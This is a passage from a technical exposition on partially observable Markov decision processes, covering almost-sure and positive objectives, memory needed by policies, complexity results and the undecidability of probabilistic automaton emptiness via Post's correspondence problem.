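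Relaxing the test to accept any support that contains a target would also give wrong answers. Suppose the first step leads with equal probability to a target or to a dead end that looks the same. The support then contains a target, but the agent has reached it with probability only one half. The pair algorithm handles both cases correctly because it finds a path from $(q_0, \{q_0, q_1\})$ to the target and none from the dead end.

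These errors concern the reformulation. Junges and colleagues' solver assigns ranks to individual states and requires every non-target state that the policy can reach to have a possible successor of lower rank. This is the same as requiring a path from every pair, so the solver avoids both errors.

### The machine again

With exact inspection, the first round starts with four safe supports, and each pair has a path to done:

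- From good in {good}, the agent can finish.
- From worn in {worn}, it can service and then finish.
- From either state in {good, worn}, it can inspect, which leads to {good} or {worn}, and then continue as above.

The algorithm deletes nothing, so {good, worn} is winning.

With noisy inspection, inspect is still the only permitted action in {good, worn}, but it now always leads back to the same support. Neither pair has a path to done, so the algorithm deletes {good, worn} in the first round. In the second round, run is no longer permitted in {good} because it can lead to the deleted support, which leaves finish and inspect.

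The verdict on {good, worn} is harsh, because noisy inspection can make us nearly certain that the machine is good. Each reading multiplies or divides the odds by $17/3$, so only the difference between the numbers of "good" and "worn" readings matters. Starting from even odds, three more "good" readings than "worn" ones bring the odds to $(17/3)^3 \approx 182$ to 1, and the probability that the machine is good to about 0.9945.

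Suppose the agent inspects until one reading is ahead by $k$ and then acts on it, finishing if "good" leads and servicing and finishing if "worn" leads. It succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + (3/17)^k}.$$

| Required lead $k$ | Probability of success | Expected number of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9698 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0.9998 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.99999997 | 14.3 |

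This is again the gap between limit-sure and almost-sure success. No algorithm can decide limit-sure reachability for all POMDPs, although a short calculation decides it for this machine.

If an inspection instead gives no reading 99 times out of 100 but is always right when it does give one, {good, worn} is winning, because the agent can keep inspecting until it gets a reading. This takes 100 inspections on average, while the noisy inspection needs about 14 to bring the risk down to one in 34 million. Many operators would prefer the noisy inspection, but it ranks lower on the almost-sure question, which doesn't account for how small a risk is or how long it takes to become certain.

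Expected cost also doesn't distinguish a small risk of failure from a large one. Chatterjee and colleagues point out in their 2014 paper that the expected total cost is infinite if every step before the target has a positive cost and the agent may never reach the target. On the noisy machine with support {good, worn}, every policy therefore has infinite expected cost, whether it breaks the machine once in seven attempts or once in 34 million.

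### Goals that recur

Many systems have no final goal. A delivery robot should keep making deliveries, and a controller should eventually settle down and stop causing faults. Three classes of objective cover such requirements:

- A Büchi objective requires the run to visit a target set infinitely often.
- A coBüchi objective requires the run to leave a bad set for good, so it may visit the set only finitely often.
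- A parity objective gives every state a whole number, its priority, and requires the highest priority that occurs infinitely often to be even. (Some papers use the lowest.)

Parity objectives include the other two and can express every requirement written in linear temporal logic, a standard language for specifying how a system should behave over time.

A small change adapts the nested algorithm to almost-sure Büchi objectives. Target states are no longer absorbing, and each pair needs a path of at least one step to a target. After every visit, the agent then has a chance of at least $q$ of reaching a target again in each block of $N$ steps, so it almost surely does. In *Probabilistic Automata over Infinite Words*, Baier, Bertrand and Größer (2009) report that a construction on sets of states decides the almost-sure Büchi problem. They also report that the almost-sure coBüchi problem is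 undecidable, which they derive from an undecidable problem about finite automata with random transitions.

With full observation, Büchi and coBüchi objectives can both be decided in polynomial time. Under partial observation, an agent with a coBüchi objective may need unlimited memory. A variant of the noisy machine also requires unlimited memory. The agent gets a new machine after every finished job and every breakdown, and each new machine is good or worn with equal probability. The agent has to finish infinitely many jobs and break only finitely many machines, which is a parity objective with priority 3 for broken, 2 for done and 1 for the rest.

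If the agent always waits for a lead of three, it breaks about one machine in 183, so it almost surely breaks infinitely many. If it instead starts with a lead of three and raises the requirement by one for every new machine, the expected number of machines it ever breaks is about 0.0066, so the number is finite with probability one. This requires the agent to remember a requirement that grows without limit. If an agent with finite memory keeps finishing jobs, its risk on each machine never falls below some fixed positive number, so it breaks machines forever.

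A coBüchi objective can impose the same requirement through a hidden flag. The flag starts as "unpaid", and each finished job switches it to "paid" with probability one half. The bad states are broken and every state where the flag is unpaid. The agent never sees the flag. If it stopped after $n$ jobs, the flag would still be unpaid with probability $2^{-n}$, so it has to keep working forever to leave the bad set with probability one.

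Unlimited memory also makes the exact probabilities matter again. Suppose the agent raises its required lead by one each time the number of machines it has handled doubles. With readings that are correct with probability 0.85, it breaks finitely many machines. With readings that are correct with probability 0.6, it breaks infinitely many, although the possible transitions are the same. The dividing line for this schedule is an accuracy of two thirds. Baier and colleagues study a small automaton with the same mechanism, in which an agent waits $k_i$ steps before its $i$-th risky move and survives all the moves with probability

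$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} \left(1 - \lambda^{k_i}\right).$$

Any change in $\lambda$ provably changes which sequences of waiting times make this product positive. An algorithm that uses only information about which transitions are possible cannot detect these differences.

### What finite memory changes

Real controllers have finite memory, so we can consider only finite-memory policies. Under such a policy, the state and the memory together form a finite Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current position. With probability one, the chain enters a recurrent class, a set of positions that it never leaves and visits infinitely often each. The policy achieves a parity objective almost surely exactly when the highest priority is even in every recurrent class the chain can reach. This condition again depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability, not on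 how large those probabilities are.

That still leaves infinitely many policies to check, because "finite" sets no limit on the amount of memory. The 2013 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues supplies one. For a POMDP with $n$ states and $d$ priorities, if any finite-memory policy wins almost surely, then one with at most $2^{3dn}$ memory states does. Trying all policies of that size would take doubly exponential time. The paper instead builds the memory into an exponentially larger POMDP, in which the current observation always determines the support, and solves that in time polynomial in its size. These are the results for the three classes:

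| Objective | Almost-sure, any policy | Almost-sure, finite memory | Positive, any policy | Positive, finite memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| coBüchi | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |

The positive coBüchi question is decidable for all policies because it reduces to safety. The 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues shows that the agent needs a path to some state from which it could avoid the bad set with certainty. This path may pass through bad states.

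The finite-memory policies in the table sometimes need to remember more than the support. The six-state example shows this for coBüchi objectives too. In its original form in the 2013 paper, the example has no unsafe state, and the objective is to visit Y and Y′ only finitely often. Alternating between a and b achieves this almost surely.

For the machine with endless jobs, the answer changes from yes to no when the controller is restricted to finite memory. An engineer may well accept that answer, since nobody can build a controller that grows more cautious forever. But the answer does not rule out a finite-memory controller that would break one machine in a billion.

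Limit-sure reachability remains undecidable even when policies are restricted to finite memory. A policy that waits for a lead of $k$ needs only finite memory for each $k$, but the amount grows as the permitted risk shrinks, and no computable bound on it holds for all POMDPs. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) proves that the question becomes NP-complete if the amount of memory is fixed in advance. This means it is among the hardest questions whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The almost-sure question is also NP-complete for policies with a fixed amount of memory.

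## What the probability-one questions cost to answer

The deletion procedure for safety and the nested algorithm for reach-avoid both take exponential time in the worst case. No algorithm can do much better, because both questions are EXPTIME-complete. The hardness proof constructs a POMDP in which the agent can stay safe with probability one exactly when a given computation accepts its input, even if that computation takes exponentially many steps.

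### Counting the supports

For each support, action and observation, the deletion procedure computes one successor support, which takes about $n^2$ operations for $n$ states. There are at most $2^n$ supports and $2^n$ rounds, so the total is at most about $4^n \cdot |A| \cdot |O| \cdot n^2$. If the algorithm stores which supports lead to which, it can delete a support and recheck only those that lead to it. This reduces the total to about $2^n \cdot |A| \cdot |O| \cdot n^2$.

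The exponent is often much smaller than $n$. If each state has one fixed observation, all the states in a support must look alike after the first step. If $n_o$ states share observation $o$, the number of supports is at most

$$\sum_{o} \left(2^{\,n_o} - 1\right).$$

For the machine without inspection, this gives $3 + 1 + 1 = 5$ supports, the ones listed earlier. The number of supports therefore depends mainly on the size of the largest group of lookalike states. If no group has more than ten states, there are at most 1,023 supports per observation, and the running time is polynomial in the size of the model.

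### Choices by the agent and choices by chance

The idea behind the lower bound is easiest to see with full observation. The 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues turns a logic circuit into an MDP with one state per gate. At an OR gate, the agent chooses which of the gate's two inputs to move to. At an AND gate, chance picks one of the two with equal probability. The circuit's inputs, each fixed as true or false, are absorbing states. The agent can reach a true input with probability one exactly when the circuit outputs "true", because an OR gate needs one true input and an AND gate needs both.

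An alternating Turing machine combines the same two kinds of choice with a memory. Like an ordinary Turing machine, which is a standard mathematical model of a computer, it has a finite set of control states and a head that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. Some of its control states are existential and others universal, and each offers a choice of moves. An existential state leads to acceptance if at least one move does, and a universal state only if every move does. *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* (2015) describes the classical way to read such a machine as a game, in which one player chooses at the existential states and the other at the universal ones. In a POMDP, the agent is the first player and chance is the second.

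Alternating machines that use a polynomial amount of tape can solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME, a known result restated in *Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* (2017). One direction holds because a tape of polynomial length has only exponentially many possible contents, so an ordinary algorithm can evaluate all the configurations in exponential time, like gates in a circuit.

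In the other direction, an alternating machine can check an exponentially long computation without storing it. It starts with a claim about one cell at one time, for example that the final cell contains "accept". It then guesses the three neighbouring symbols one step earlier that would produce this symbol, universally chooses which of the three to check next, and repeats this back to the start of the computation. It stores only a time, a position and a few symbols, and the time and position take polynomially many bits.

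A POMDP can simulate such a machine efficiently in this way because it can store the tape in the belief support, whereas an MDP would need a separate state for every possible tape.

### How a POMDP stores the tape

*Opacity Issues in Games with Imperfect Information* (2011) uses this method for games, and it also works for POMDPs. Suppose the machine's tape has $m$ cells. Each state of the POMDP records the control state, the position of the head, the number $j$ of a single cell, and the symbol in that cell. The agent sees the control state, the head position and each move the machine makes, but never sees $j$ or the recorded symbol. The simulation then works as follows:

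1. Chance picks $j$ from the $m$ cells with equal probability, and the POMDP records the initial symbol in cell $j$.
2. The agent announces the symbol under the head. If the control state is existential, the agent also chooses one of the moves available for that symbol.
3. If the head is at cell $j$ and the announcement is false, the process enters the unsafe state.
4. Otherwise the machine makes its move. If the control state is universal, chance picks the move. If the head was at cell $j$, the recorded symbol changes to the one just written.
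5. If the machine accepts, the process enters a safe absorbing state. If the machine rejects, the process enters the unsafe state. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

While the agent tells the truth, the support contains exactly $m$ states, one for each cell, and each state records the cell's position and symbol. If the tape reads 0, 1, 1, the hidden parts of these states are (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1). Each state describes only one cell, but the support describes the whole tape. A machine with 20 control states, two symbols and 100 cells needs about $20 \cdot 100^2 \cdot 2 = 400{,}000$ POMDP states, while its tape has $2^{100}$ possible contents.

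If the machine accepts its input, the agent can stay safe whatever the random outcomes by remembering the tape, announcing every symbol correctly and choosing the right existential moves.

If the machine does not accept, every policy fails with positive probability. A truthful agent fails because some sequence of universal moves leads to rejection, and that sequence is drawn with positive probability. A false announcement fails when the head is at the recorded cell, which has probability $1/m$ because nothing the agent has seen depends on $j$. An algorithm for almost-sure safety would therefore also decide whether the machine accepts.

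The machine might run forever. Suppose a universal state offers the moves "accept" and "try again". The machine does not accept, because one branch tries again forever, but the agent would stay safe on that branch. The 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues adds a step counter to the tape and makes the machine reject if the counter runs out. The machine has only exponentially many configurations, so a counter of polynomial length can cover every step it needs. The branch that kept trying again now ends in rejection after finitely many coin tosses, so rejection has positive probability.

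The same POMDP, with the accepting state as the target, shows that almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-hard. For positive safety, the process restarts after each acceptance with a new randomly chosen $j$. As with the restarts described earlier, the agent can then stay safe forever if the machine accepts its input, and otherwise fails with probability one. In all three cases the agent can see the unsafe and accepting states, so the hardness does not come from failures the agent cannot notice.

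These results began with games of imperfect information, for which Reif proved in 1984 that deciding reachability is EXPTIME-hard. The 2007 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues gives a detailed proof and extends it to winning with probability one. The 2009 paper credits the bound for safety games to Dietmar Berwanger and Laurent Doyen (2008). That bound carries over to almost-sure safety in POMDPs because chance can be treated as an opponent there. The 2009 paper proves the bounds for almost-sure reachability and positive safety by replacing the opponent's choices with uniformly random ones.

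Luca de Alfaro sketched a two-line hardness proof for positive safety in 1999, but Chatterjee and colleagues could not reconstruct it. The sketch suggests simulating a nondeterministic machine, which has existential choices but no universal ones. If the machine uses polynomial space, this proves only PSPACE-hardness, and if it runs in exponential time, it would prove NEXPTIME-hardness, which is difficult to reconcile with the known exponential-time algorithm.

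Restricting the shape of the transition graph may not help either. *Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* proves that reachability games of imperfect information remain EXPTIME-hard even on graphs with entanglement at most 2 and directed path-width at most 3, two standard measures of how tangled a graph's cycles are. In the proof, one player writes out a machine's successive configurations while the other secretly memorises a position and the symbols around it, then checks that position in the next configuration.

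### What makes the questions easier or harder

If observations give no information, almost-sure and positive safety are PSPACE-complete, a result Chatterjee and colleagues (2011) credit to Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan (2009). In this case, a policy is a single sequence of actions, so an algorithm can decide almost-sure safety by guessing the actions one at a time, storing only the current support and a step counter. If every support is safe for $2^n$ steps, the answer is yes, by the earlier repetition argument. For 40 states, this takes about 80 bits. A standard technique removes the guessing but roughly squares the memory.

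The lower bound comes from the same tape construction without universal states. The agent can then predict every move, so it needs no observations, and the POMDP simulates an ordinary polynomial-space machine. The question is easy to decide when the agent observes everything. It is harder with partial observation than with none, because chance can then make choices that the agent has to respond to.

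Positive reachability is easy in every case. The 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues reduces it to finding a path in the graph of states. If a path to the target exists, an agent that picks all its actions uniformly at random follows it with positive probability, whatever the agent observes. The question is therefore NLOGSPACE-complete, meaning that a guessing algorithm needs only logarithmic memory in the size of the model. For a million states, it can store the current state and a step counter in about 40 bits.

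| Question | Full observation | Partial observation | No informative observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reachability | NLOGSPACE-complete | NLOGSPACE-complete | NLOGSPACE-complete |
| Almost-sure reachability | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Almost-sure safety | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Positive safety | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

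In all these results, the size of the input is the number of states listed in it. Engineers usually describe a model by variables instead, such as a robot's position, its battery level and whether a door is open. Thirty yes-or-no variables describe about a billion states, and so up to $2^{2^{30}}$ supports. The deletion procedure can then take time doubly exponential in the length of the description.

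The tape construction shows that this is also unavoidable in the worst case. The POMDP can store the head position and $j$ as binary numbers, and together they need only about $2m$ bits for a tape with $2^m$ cells. The rules remain short because they only compare these numbers and move the head by one cell. The POMDP can therefore simulate an alternating machine with exponentially many cells. As *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games* notes, these machines are equivalent to ordinary ones that run in doubly exponential time.

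A second decision-maker can have the same effect even if the model lists every state. *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information* (2009) proves that deciding whether a player can win with probability one takes doubly exponential time in the worst case if both players have imperfect information.

### How much a policy has to remember

The 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues also uses loops of prime length, like those in the earlier three-loop example, to show that a policy may need a very large number of memory states. Four loops with 2, 3, 5 and 7 states, plus a visible start state and an unsafe state, make 19 states in total. The agent can't tell the 17 loop states apart by observation. From the start state, it moves at random to the first state of one of the loops.

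The agent has one action named after each loop and a fifth action, reset. A named action returns the process to the start with probability one half and otherwise moves it one state along its loop. As before, the exception is that the action named after a loop is unsafe in that loop's last state. Reset returns the process to the start from the last state of any loop and is unsafe everywhere else.

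Suppose the agent has seen $j$ loop observations in a row. If it is in the 2-loop, it is in that loop's last state when 2 divides $j$, and the same rule applies to the 3-, 5- and 7-loops. If one of the four primes does not divide $j$, the action named after that prime's loop is safe and reset is not. If all four divide $j$, which first happens at $j = 2 \cdot 3 \cdot 5 \cdot 7 = 210$, every named action is unsafe and only reset is safe. The agent therefore has to reset at exactly step 210.

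A policy with fewer than 210 memory states cannot do this. Over the first 210 steps, it must be in the same memory state at two different steps. Skipping everything between those two steps gives a shorter possible history, on which the policy reaches the memory state of step 210 too early. If the policy resets in that memory state, it fails on the shorter history, and if it does not, it fails at step 210. The same argument covers randomised policies.

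With the first ten primes, the model has 131 states and a safe policy needs at least 6,469,693,230 memory states. For a model with $n$ states, this bound grows roughly like $e^{\sqrt{n \ln n}}$, faster than any polynomial but slower than $2^n$.

The policy needs so much memory because it must stay safe over an infinite run. Thirty memory states are enough for the first 30 steps after each start, and only about one excursion in a billion lasts longer. But the agent keeps returning to the start, so a policy with 30 memory states eventually fails with probability one.

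The paper's reachability version has only two actions, "tick" and "stop". Ticking moves the agent along its loop. Stopping leads to the goal from the last state of a loop and to a dead end from anywhere else. To reach the goal with probability one, the agent has to tick 210 times, or a multiple of 210, before stopping.

Many memory states can fit in little storage. A counter up to 210 fits in 8 bits, and an agent can always track the support with one bit per state. Working out which actions are permitted in each support is much harder.

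### Searching for small policies

Many models do not need policies this large. The algorithm in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) therefore searches first for memoryless policies, which choose actions from the current observation alone. For the machine with exact inspection, it is enough to finish after "looks good", service after "looks worn", and inspect otherwise.

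Their method translates the search into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. The exact probabilities of the policy's actions don't matter, so the formula only has to say which actions the policy may take. It has three groups of variables:

- whether the policy may take a given action in a given state;
- whether the policy can reach a given state;
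- whether the policy has a path of at most $j$ steps from a given state to the target.

The formula requires the policy to allow the same actions in states that look alike, and to have a path of at most $k$ steps to the target from every state it can reach. If no assignment satisfies the formula when $k$ equals the number of states, no memoryless policy solves the problem. For that $k$, the number of variables is quadratic in the number of states, and the number of clauses (the individual conditions in the formula) is cubic. The solver can start with a small $k$ and increase it if necessary. To search for policies with $m$ memory states, the method looks for a memoryless policy in a POMDP $m$ times larger.

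The solver by Junges and colleagues also looks for simple policies, but builds on those it has already found. Once it has found a policy that wins from certain states, it adds a shortcut, a new action that leads to the target from those states and to an unsafe state from all others. Then it searches for a memoryless policy again, with the shortcut available.

They illustrate this with a small maze in which three passages lead south from the left end, middle and right end of a corridor. The goal is at the bottom of the middle passage, and the other two end in traps. The cells halfway down the passages look alike, but the agent has to go north from the outer two and south from the middle one, so no memoryless policy wins from the outer passages. A memoryless policy does win from the two ends of the corridor. Once the solver has added that policy as a shortcut, the agent can go north from an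 outer passage and then take the shortcut.

The solver repeats this until it finds no new winning supports. Every support it reports is winning, but it may miss others unless it also searches policies with more memory. The ranks described earlier replace the path limit $k$, so nobody has to choose $k$ in advance.

### Running times

Junges and colleagues tested the solver in 2020 on twelve instances from six families of grid worlds. In Rocks, for example, a robot has to sample rocks to find out which are dangerous, and in Evade a robot with limited vision has to get past a faster pursuer. Each run used one core of a MacBook Pro, with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory.

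They compared it with their own implementation of the 2015 method. In one setup they chose the best memory size and path limit for each instance by hand, and in the other they always used two memory states and a limit of 30. They also tried an exact method, which stores the support graph compactly as a decision diagram and analyses it with a standard model checker. The table gives times in seconds for the second instance listed in each family. "First policy" means finding a winning policy from the initial belief, and "full search" means continuing until the solver finds no new winning supports.

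| Instance | States | Possible supports | Shortcuts, first policy | Shortcuts, full search | 2015 method, tuned | 2015 method, fixed | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 816 | $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 226 | 753 | over 15 min | over 15 min | over 15 min |
| Refuel | 302 | $7.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 2 | 3 | under 1 | 37 | out of memory |
| Evade | 8,108 | $4.4 \times 10^{11}$ | 576 | 613 | 270 | over 15 min | over 15 min |
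| Avoid | 13,021 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | 40 | 745 | 53 | over 15 min | over 15 min |
| Intercept | 4,705 | $2.7 \times 10^{9}$ | 2 | 86 | 1 | 18 | over 15 min |
| Obstacle | 65 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | under 1 | 30 | 195 | no policy found | out of memory |

The shortcut method finished on all twelve instances, and the exact method on three. With fixed settings, the 2015 method solved four, timed out on six and found no policy on the other two. With hand-tuned settings, it solved eleven and was faster than the shortcut method on five of them, but those times don't include the work of tuning.

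These results are consistent with the hardness proofs because the benchmarks are much easier than the worst case. The Avoid instance in the table has 13,021 states and 8,584 observations, so on average only one or two states share an observation. Its count of possible supports implies that at most 58 states share any one observation, so the exponent is at most 58 rather than 13,021.

The policies were also small. In nine of the eleven instances that the tuned 2015 method solved, one or two memory states were enough. The path limit was never above 50, and for this Avoid instance it was 25. With that limit, the formula has about 326,000 path variables. It would have about 170 million if the limit were the number of states.

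A winning policy also existed in every instance. A small winning policy is easy to check once a solver has found it, but showing that none exists can require ruling out policies with exponentially many memory states. If the shortcut method stops without covering the initial belief, a winning policy may still exist. Junges and colleagues report that the regions they found matched the largest possible ones on these benchmarks. Their exact method, which computes the largest region, finished on only three instances, so it can confirm the match only on those.

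## Why no algorithm can compare the safety probability with a threshold

An algorithm can always answer the almost-sure and positive safety questions, although it may need exponential time. But no algorithm can always decide whether some policy stays safe with probability above a threshold $\lambda$, because any algorithm gives a wrong answer or no answer on some POMDPs. This is true even if the observations give the agent no information, so that it could do equally well by choosing all its actions in advance.

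The proof first shows that no algorithm can decide a similar question about automata that read finite words. It then turns such an automaton into a POMDP with a safety objective.

### The emptiness problem and its history

A probabilistic finite automaton (PFA) has finitely many states, some of them accepting, and reads a word one letter at a time. Each letter moves it to a random next state, with probabilities that depend on the letter and the current state. We write $P(w)$ for the probability that the PFA is in an accepting state after reading the word $w$. The PFA emptiness problem asks whether any word $w$ has $P(w) > \lambda$.

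A PFA is a POMDP without useful observations. Its letters are the actions, and a word is a plan that the agent follows blindly.

The emptiness problem is easy for an ordinary finite automaton. If the automaton accepts any word, it accepts one with fewer letters than it has states, because a longer word visits some state twice and we can cut out the part in between. A PFA has no such bound. After each word it has a probability distribution over its states, and the distribution may never repeat.

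Michael Rabin began the study of PFAs in 1963, and Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved in 1969 that the emptiness problem is undecidable. Azaria Paz reproduced their proof in a 1971 monograph and credited them in the chapter notes. Rote (2024) found in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* that almost everyone since has credited Paz instead.

Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched a different proof in 1989 as part of their work on interactive proofs with limited memory. In *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness* (2009), Lipton described the result as showing that randomness can turn a weak model of computation into one that can compute anything. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Condon published the proof in detail in 2003 and used it to show that problems in probabilistic planning are undecidable.

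### Post's correspondence problem

The 1969 proof starts from the Post correspondence problem. The input is a finite list of pairs of strings. We choose a sequence of pairs, using each pair as often as we like, and write their first strings in one row and their second strings in another. The problem is to decide whether some nonempty sequence gives the same string in both rows.

Take the two pairs

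$$a = (1,\; 12), \qquad b = (21,\; 1).$$

The sequence $ab$ is a solution because both rows give 121, the first as 1 followed by 21 and the second as 12 followed by 1. The sequence $ba$ is not a solution because its rows are 211 and 112.

No algorithm can solve this puzzle for every list of pairs. For any computer program, one can construct a list in which the rows have to spell out a run of the program, step by step. One row stays a step ahead of the other, and the other can catch up only if the program halts. An algorithm for the puzzle could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Turlough Neary proved in 2015 that the problem is undecidable even for lists of five pairs.

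### Turning strings into probabilities

To connect the puzzle with PFAs, we use one letter for each pair and build an automaton whose acceptance probability encodes a whole row. We write the strings with the digits 1 and 2 and read them as fractions in base 3, with the last digit counting most. A string $s = d_1 d_2 \ldots d_n$ gets the number

$$v(s) = \frac{d_n}{3} + \frac{d_{n-1}}{3^2} + \cdots + \frac{d_1}{3^n}.$$

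Different strings get different numbers because we can recover $s$ from $v(s)$. If we multiply $v(s)$ by 3, the whole part is the last digit of $s$, and the fractional part is the number for the string without that digit. We repeat this with the fractional part until it is zero. If we allowed the digit 0, the strings 1 and 01 would both get the number 1/3. Rote reports that this is why Nasu and Honda used base 3 with only the digits 1 and 2.

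If we append a string $t$ with $|t|$ digits to $s$, the digits of $s$ move $|t|$ places down:

$$v(st) = v(t) + 3^{-|t|}\, v(s).$$

An automaton with two states, off and on, can carry out this calculation. It starts in off, and on is the accepting state. When it reads a letter whose string is $t$, it moves from off to on with probability $v(t)$, and stays in on with probability $v(t) + 3^{-|t|}$. Neither number is above one, because the largest possible $v(t)$ is $1 - 3^{-|t|}$, for a string of 2s. If the automaton was in on with probability $v(s)$, the new probability is

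$$\bigl(1 - v(s)\bigr)\, v(t) + v(s)\bigl(v(t) + 3^{-|t|}\bigr) = v(t) + 3^{-|t|}\, v(s) = v(st).$$

The probability of being in on is therefore always the number of the row so far. We need one such automaton for each row. For our two pairs, they have these transition probabilities:

| Letter | First row: string | Off to on | On to on | Second row: string | Off to on | On to on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
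| $a$ | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 12 | 7/9 | 8/9 |
| $b$ | 21 | 5/9 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

After $a$, the first automaton is in state on with probability 1/3. After $a$ and then $b$, the probability is $\tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{5}{9} + \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{16}{27}$. The second automaton is in state on with probability 7/9 after $a$, and with probability $\tfrac{2}{9} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{7}{9} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{16}{27}$ after $a$ and then $b$. The two final probabilities are equal because both rows are 121.

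### Testing whether two probabilities are equal

The puzzle is now to decide whether some nonempty word has the same acceptance probability in two automata. We next need a single automaton whose acceptance probability is above a threshold exactly for such words.

Let $x$ and $y$ be the two acceptance probabilities for a word, and let $d = x - y$. The new automaton runs two independent tests on the word and accepts if both succeed. The first test begins with a coin toss. On heads, it runs the first row's automaton and succeeds if that ends in on. On tails, it runs the second row's automaton and succeeds if that ends in off. The second test is the same with the two rows swapped. The probability that both succeed is

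$$\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1-y}{2}\right)\left(\frac{y}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2}\right) = \frac{1+d}{2} \cdot \frac{1-d}{2} = \frac14 - \frac{d^2}{4}.$$

This equals 1/4 if the word is a solution and is smaller otherwise. The method comes from a 2010 proof by Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj, which Rote finds conceptually simpler than Nasu and Honda's mixture of three automata.

The emptiness problem asks for a probability above the threshold, however, and so far a solution only reaches it. We therefore add a small bonus, which has to lift the solutions above the threshold without lifting anything else. The bonus automaton accepts a word of $|w|$ letters with probability $\tfrac14 \cdot 81^{-|w|}$. It starts in an accepting state with probability 1/4, stays there with probability 1/81 at each letter, and otherwise moves to a rejecting state for good. If a coin toss at the start decides whether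 to run the two tests or the bonus automaton, the overall acceptance probability is

$$P(w) = \frac12\left(\frac14 - \frac{d^2}{4}\right) + \frac12 \cdot \frac14 \cdot 81^{-|w|} = \frac18 - \frac{d^2}{8} + \frac{81^{-|w|}}{8}.$$

The bonus is small enough because a nonzero $d$ cannot be arbitrarily close to zero for a word of a given length. Each letter adds at most two digits to a row, so $x$ and $y$ are multiples of $9^{-|w|}$. If they differ, they differ by at least $9^{-|w|}$, so $d^2$ is at least $81^{-|w|}$ and cancels the bonus. For pairs whose strings have up to $z$ digits, the same argument works with $9^z$ in place of 81.

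| Word | First row | Second row | $x$ | $y$ | $P(w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 12 | 1/3 | 7/9 | 11/108 ≈ 0.1019 |
| $b$ | 21 | 1 | 5/9 | 1/3 | 13/108 ≈ 0.1204 |
| $ba$ | 211 | 112 | 14/27 | 22/27 | ≈ 0.1140 |
| $ab$ | 121 | 121 | 16/27 | 16/27 | 1/8 + 1/52,488 ≈ 0.125019 |

We must exclude the empty word because it makes both rows empty, so $d = 0$ and the formula gives $P = 1/4$ for every list of pairs, including those without a solution. We add a rejecting start state and have the automaton make its initial random choices together with its first move. The empty word then has acceptance probability zero, and the acceptance probabilities of all other words stay the same.

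So the list of pairs has a solution exactly when some word has $P(w) > 1/8$. An algorithm for PFA emptiness would therefore solve the correspondence problem, which is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists. The automaton needs only 19 states, $4 \times 4 = 16$ for the two tests plus the start state, the bonus state and the rejecting state. Only the number of letters and the transition probabilities depend on the list.

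The threshold need not be 1/8. If the automaton immediately rejects with probability $1 - 8\lambda$, the threshold drops to $\lambda$. If it instead immediately accepts with a suitable probability, the threshold rises. For a threshold of 1/2, that probability is 3/7, because $\tfrac37 + \tfrac47 \cdot \tfrac18 = \tfrac12$.

### A proof with a wide margin

The comparison is undecidable even when it requires little precision. In the proof above, a solution beats the threshold by only a tiny amount. In Condon and Lipton's proof, however, each automaton either accepts some word with probability above 0.99 or accepts every word with probability at most 0.01, and no algorithm can always tell which.

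The proof starts from a counter machine, a simple computer with a finite control and two counters that hold whole numbers. At each step it can test whether a counter is zero and raise or lower each counter by one. Marvin Minsky proved in 1961 that such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can, so no algorithm can decide whether a given counter machine halts.

The PFA reads a record of a halting run, in which a counter value of n appears as n copies of a symbol. An ordinary finite automaton can check most of this record, including the start, the end and the control states. It cannot check whether a counter value matches the one before, because the values can be arbitrarily large and the automaton has only finitely many states.

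The PFA compares two blocks of lengths $i$ and $j$ by tossing four coins:

- It tosses the red coin twice for each symbol in the first block.
- It tosses the orange coin twice for each symbol in the second block.
- It tosses the blue coin and the green coin once each for every symbol in both blocks.

It then checks which coins came up heads every time. If red or orange did and neither blue nor green did, the outcome is "different". If blue or green did and neither red nor orange did, the outcome is "same". Otherwise there is no outcome, which is by far the most common case. The red coin comes up heads every time with probability $2^{-2i}$, the orange coin with probability $2^{-2j}$, and the other two with probability $2^{-(i+j)}$ each. Leaving aside the rare overlaps, the ratio of "different" to "same" is

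$$\frac{2^{-2i} + 2^{-2j}}{2 \cdot 2^{-(i+j)}} = \frac{2^{\,j-i} + 2^{\,i-j}}{2}.$$

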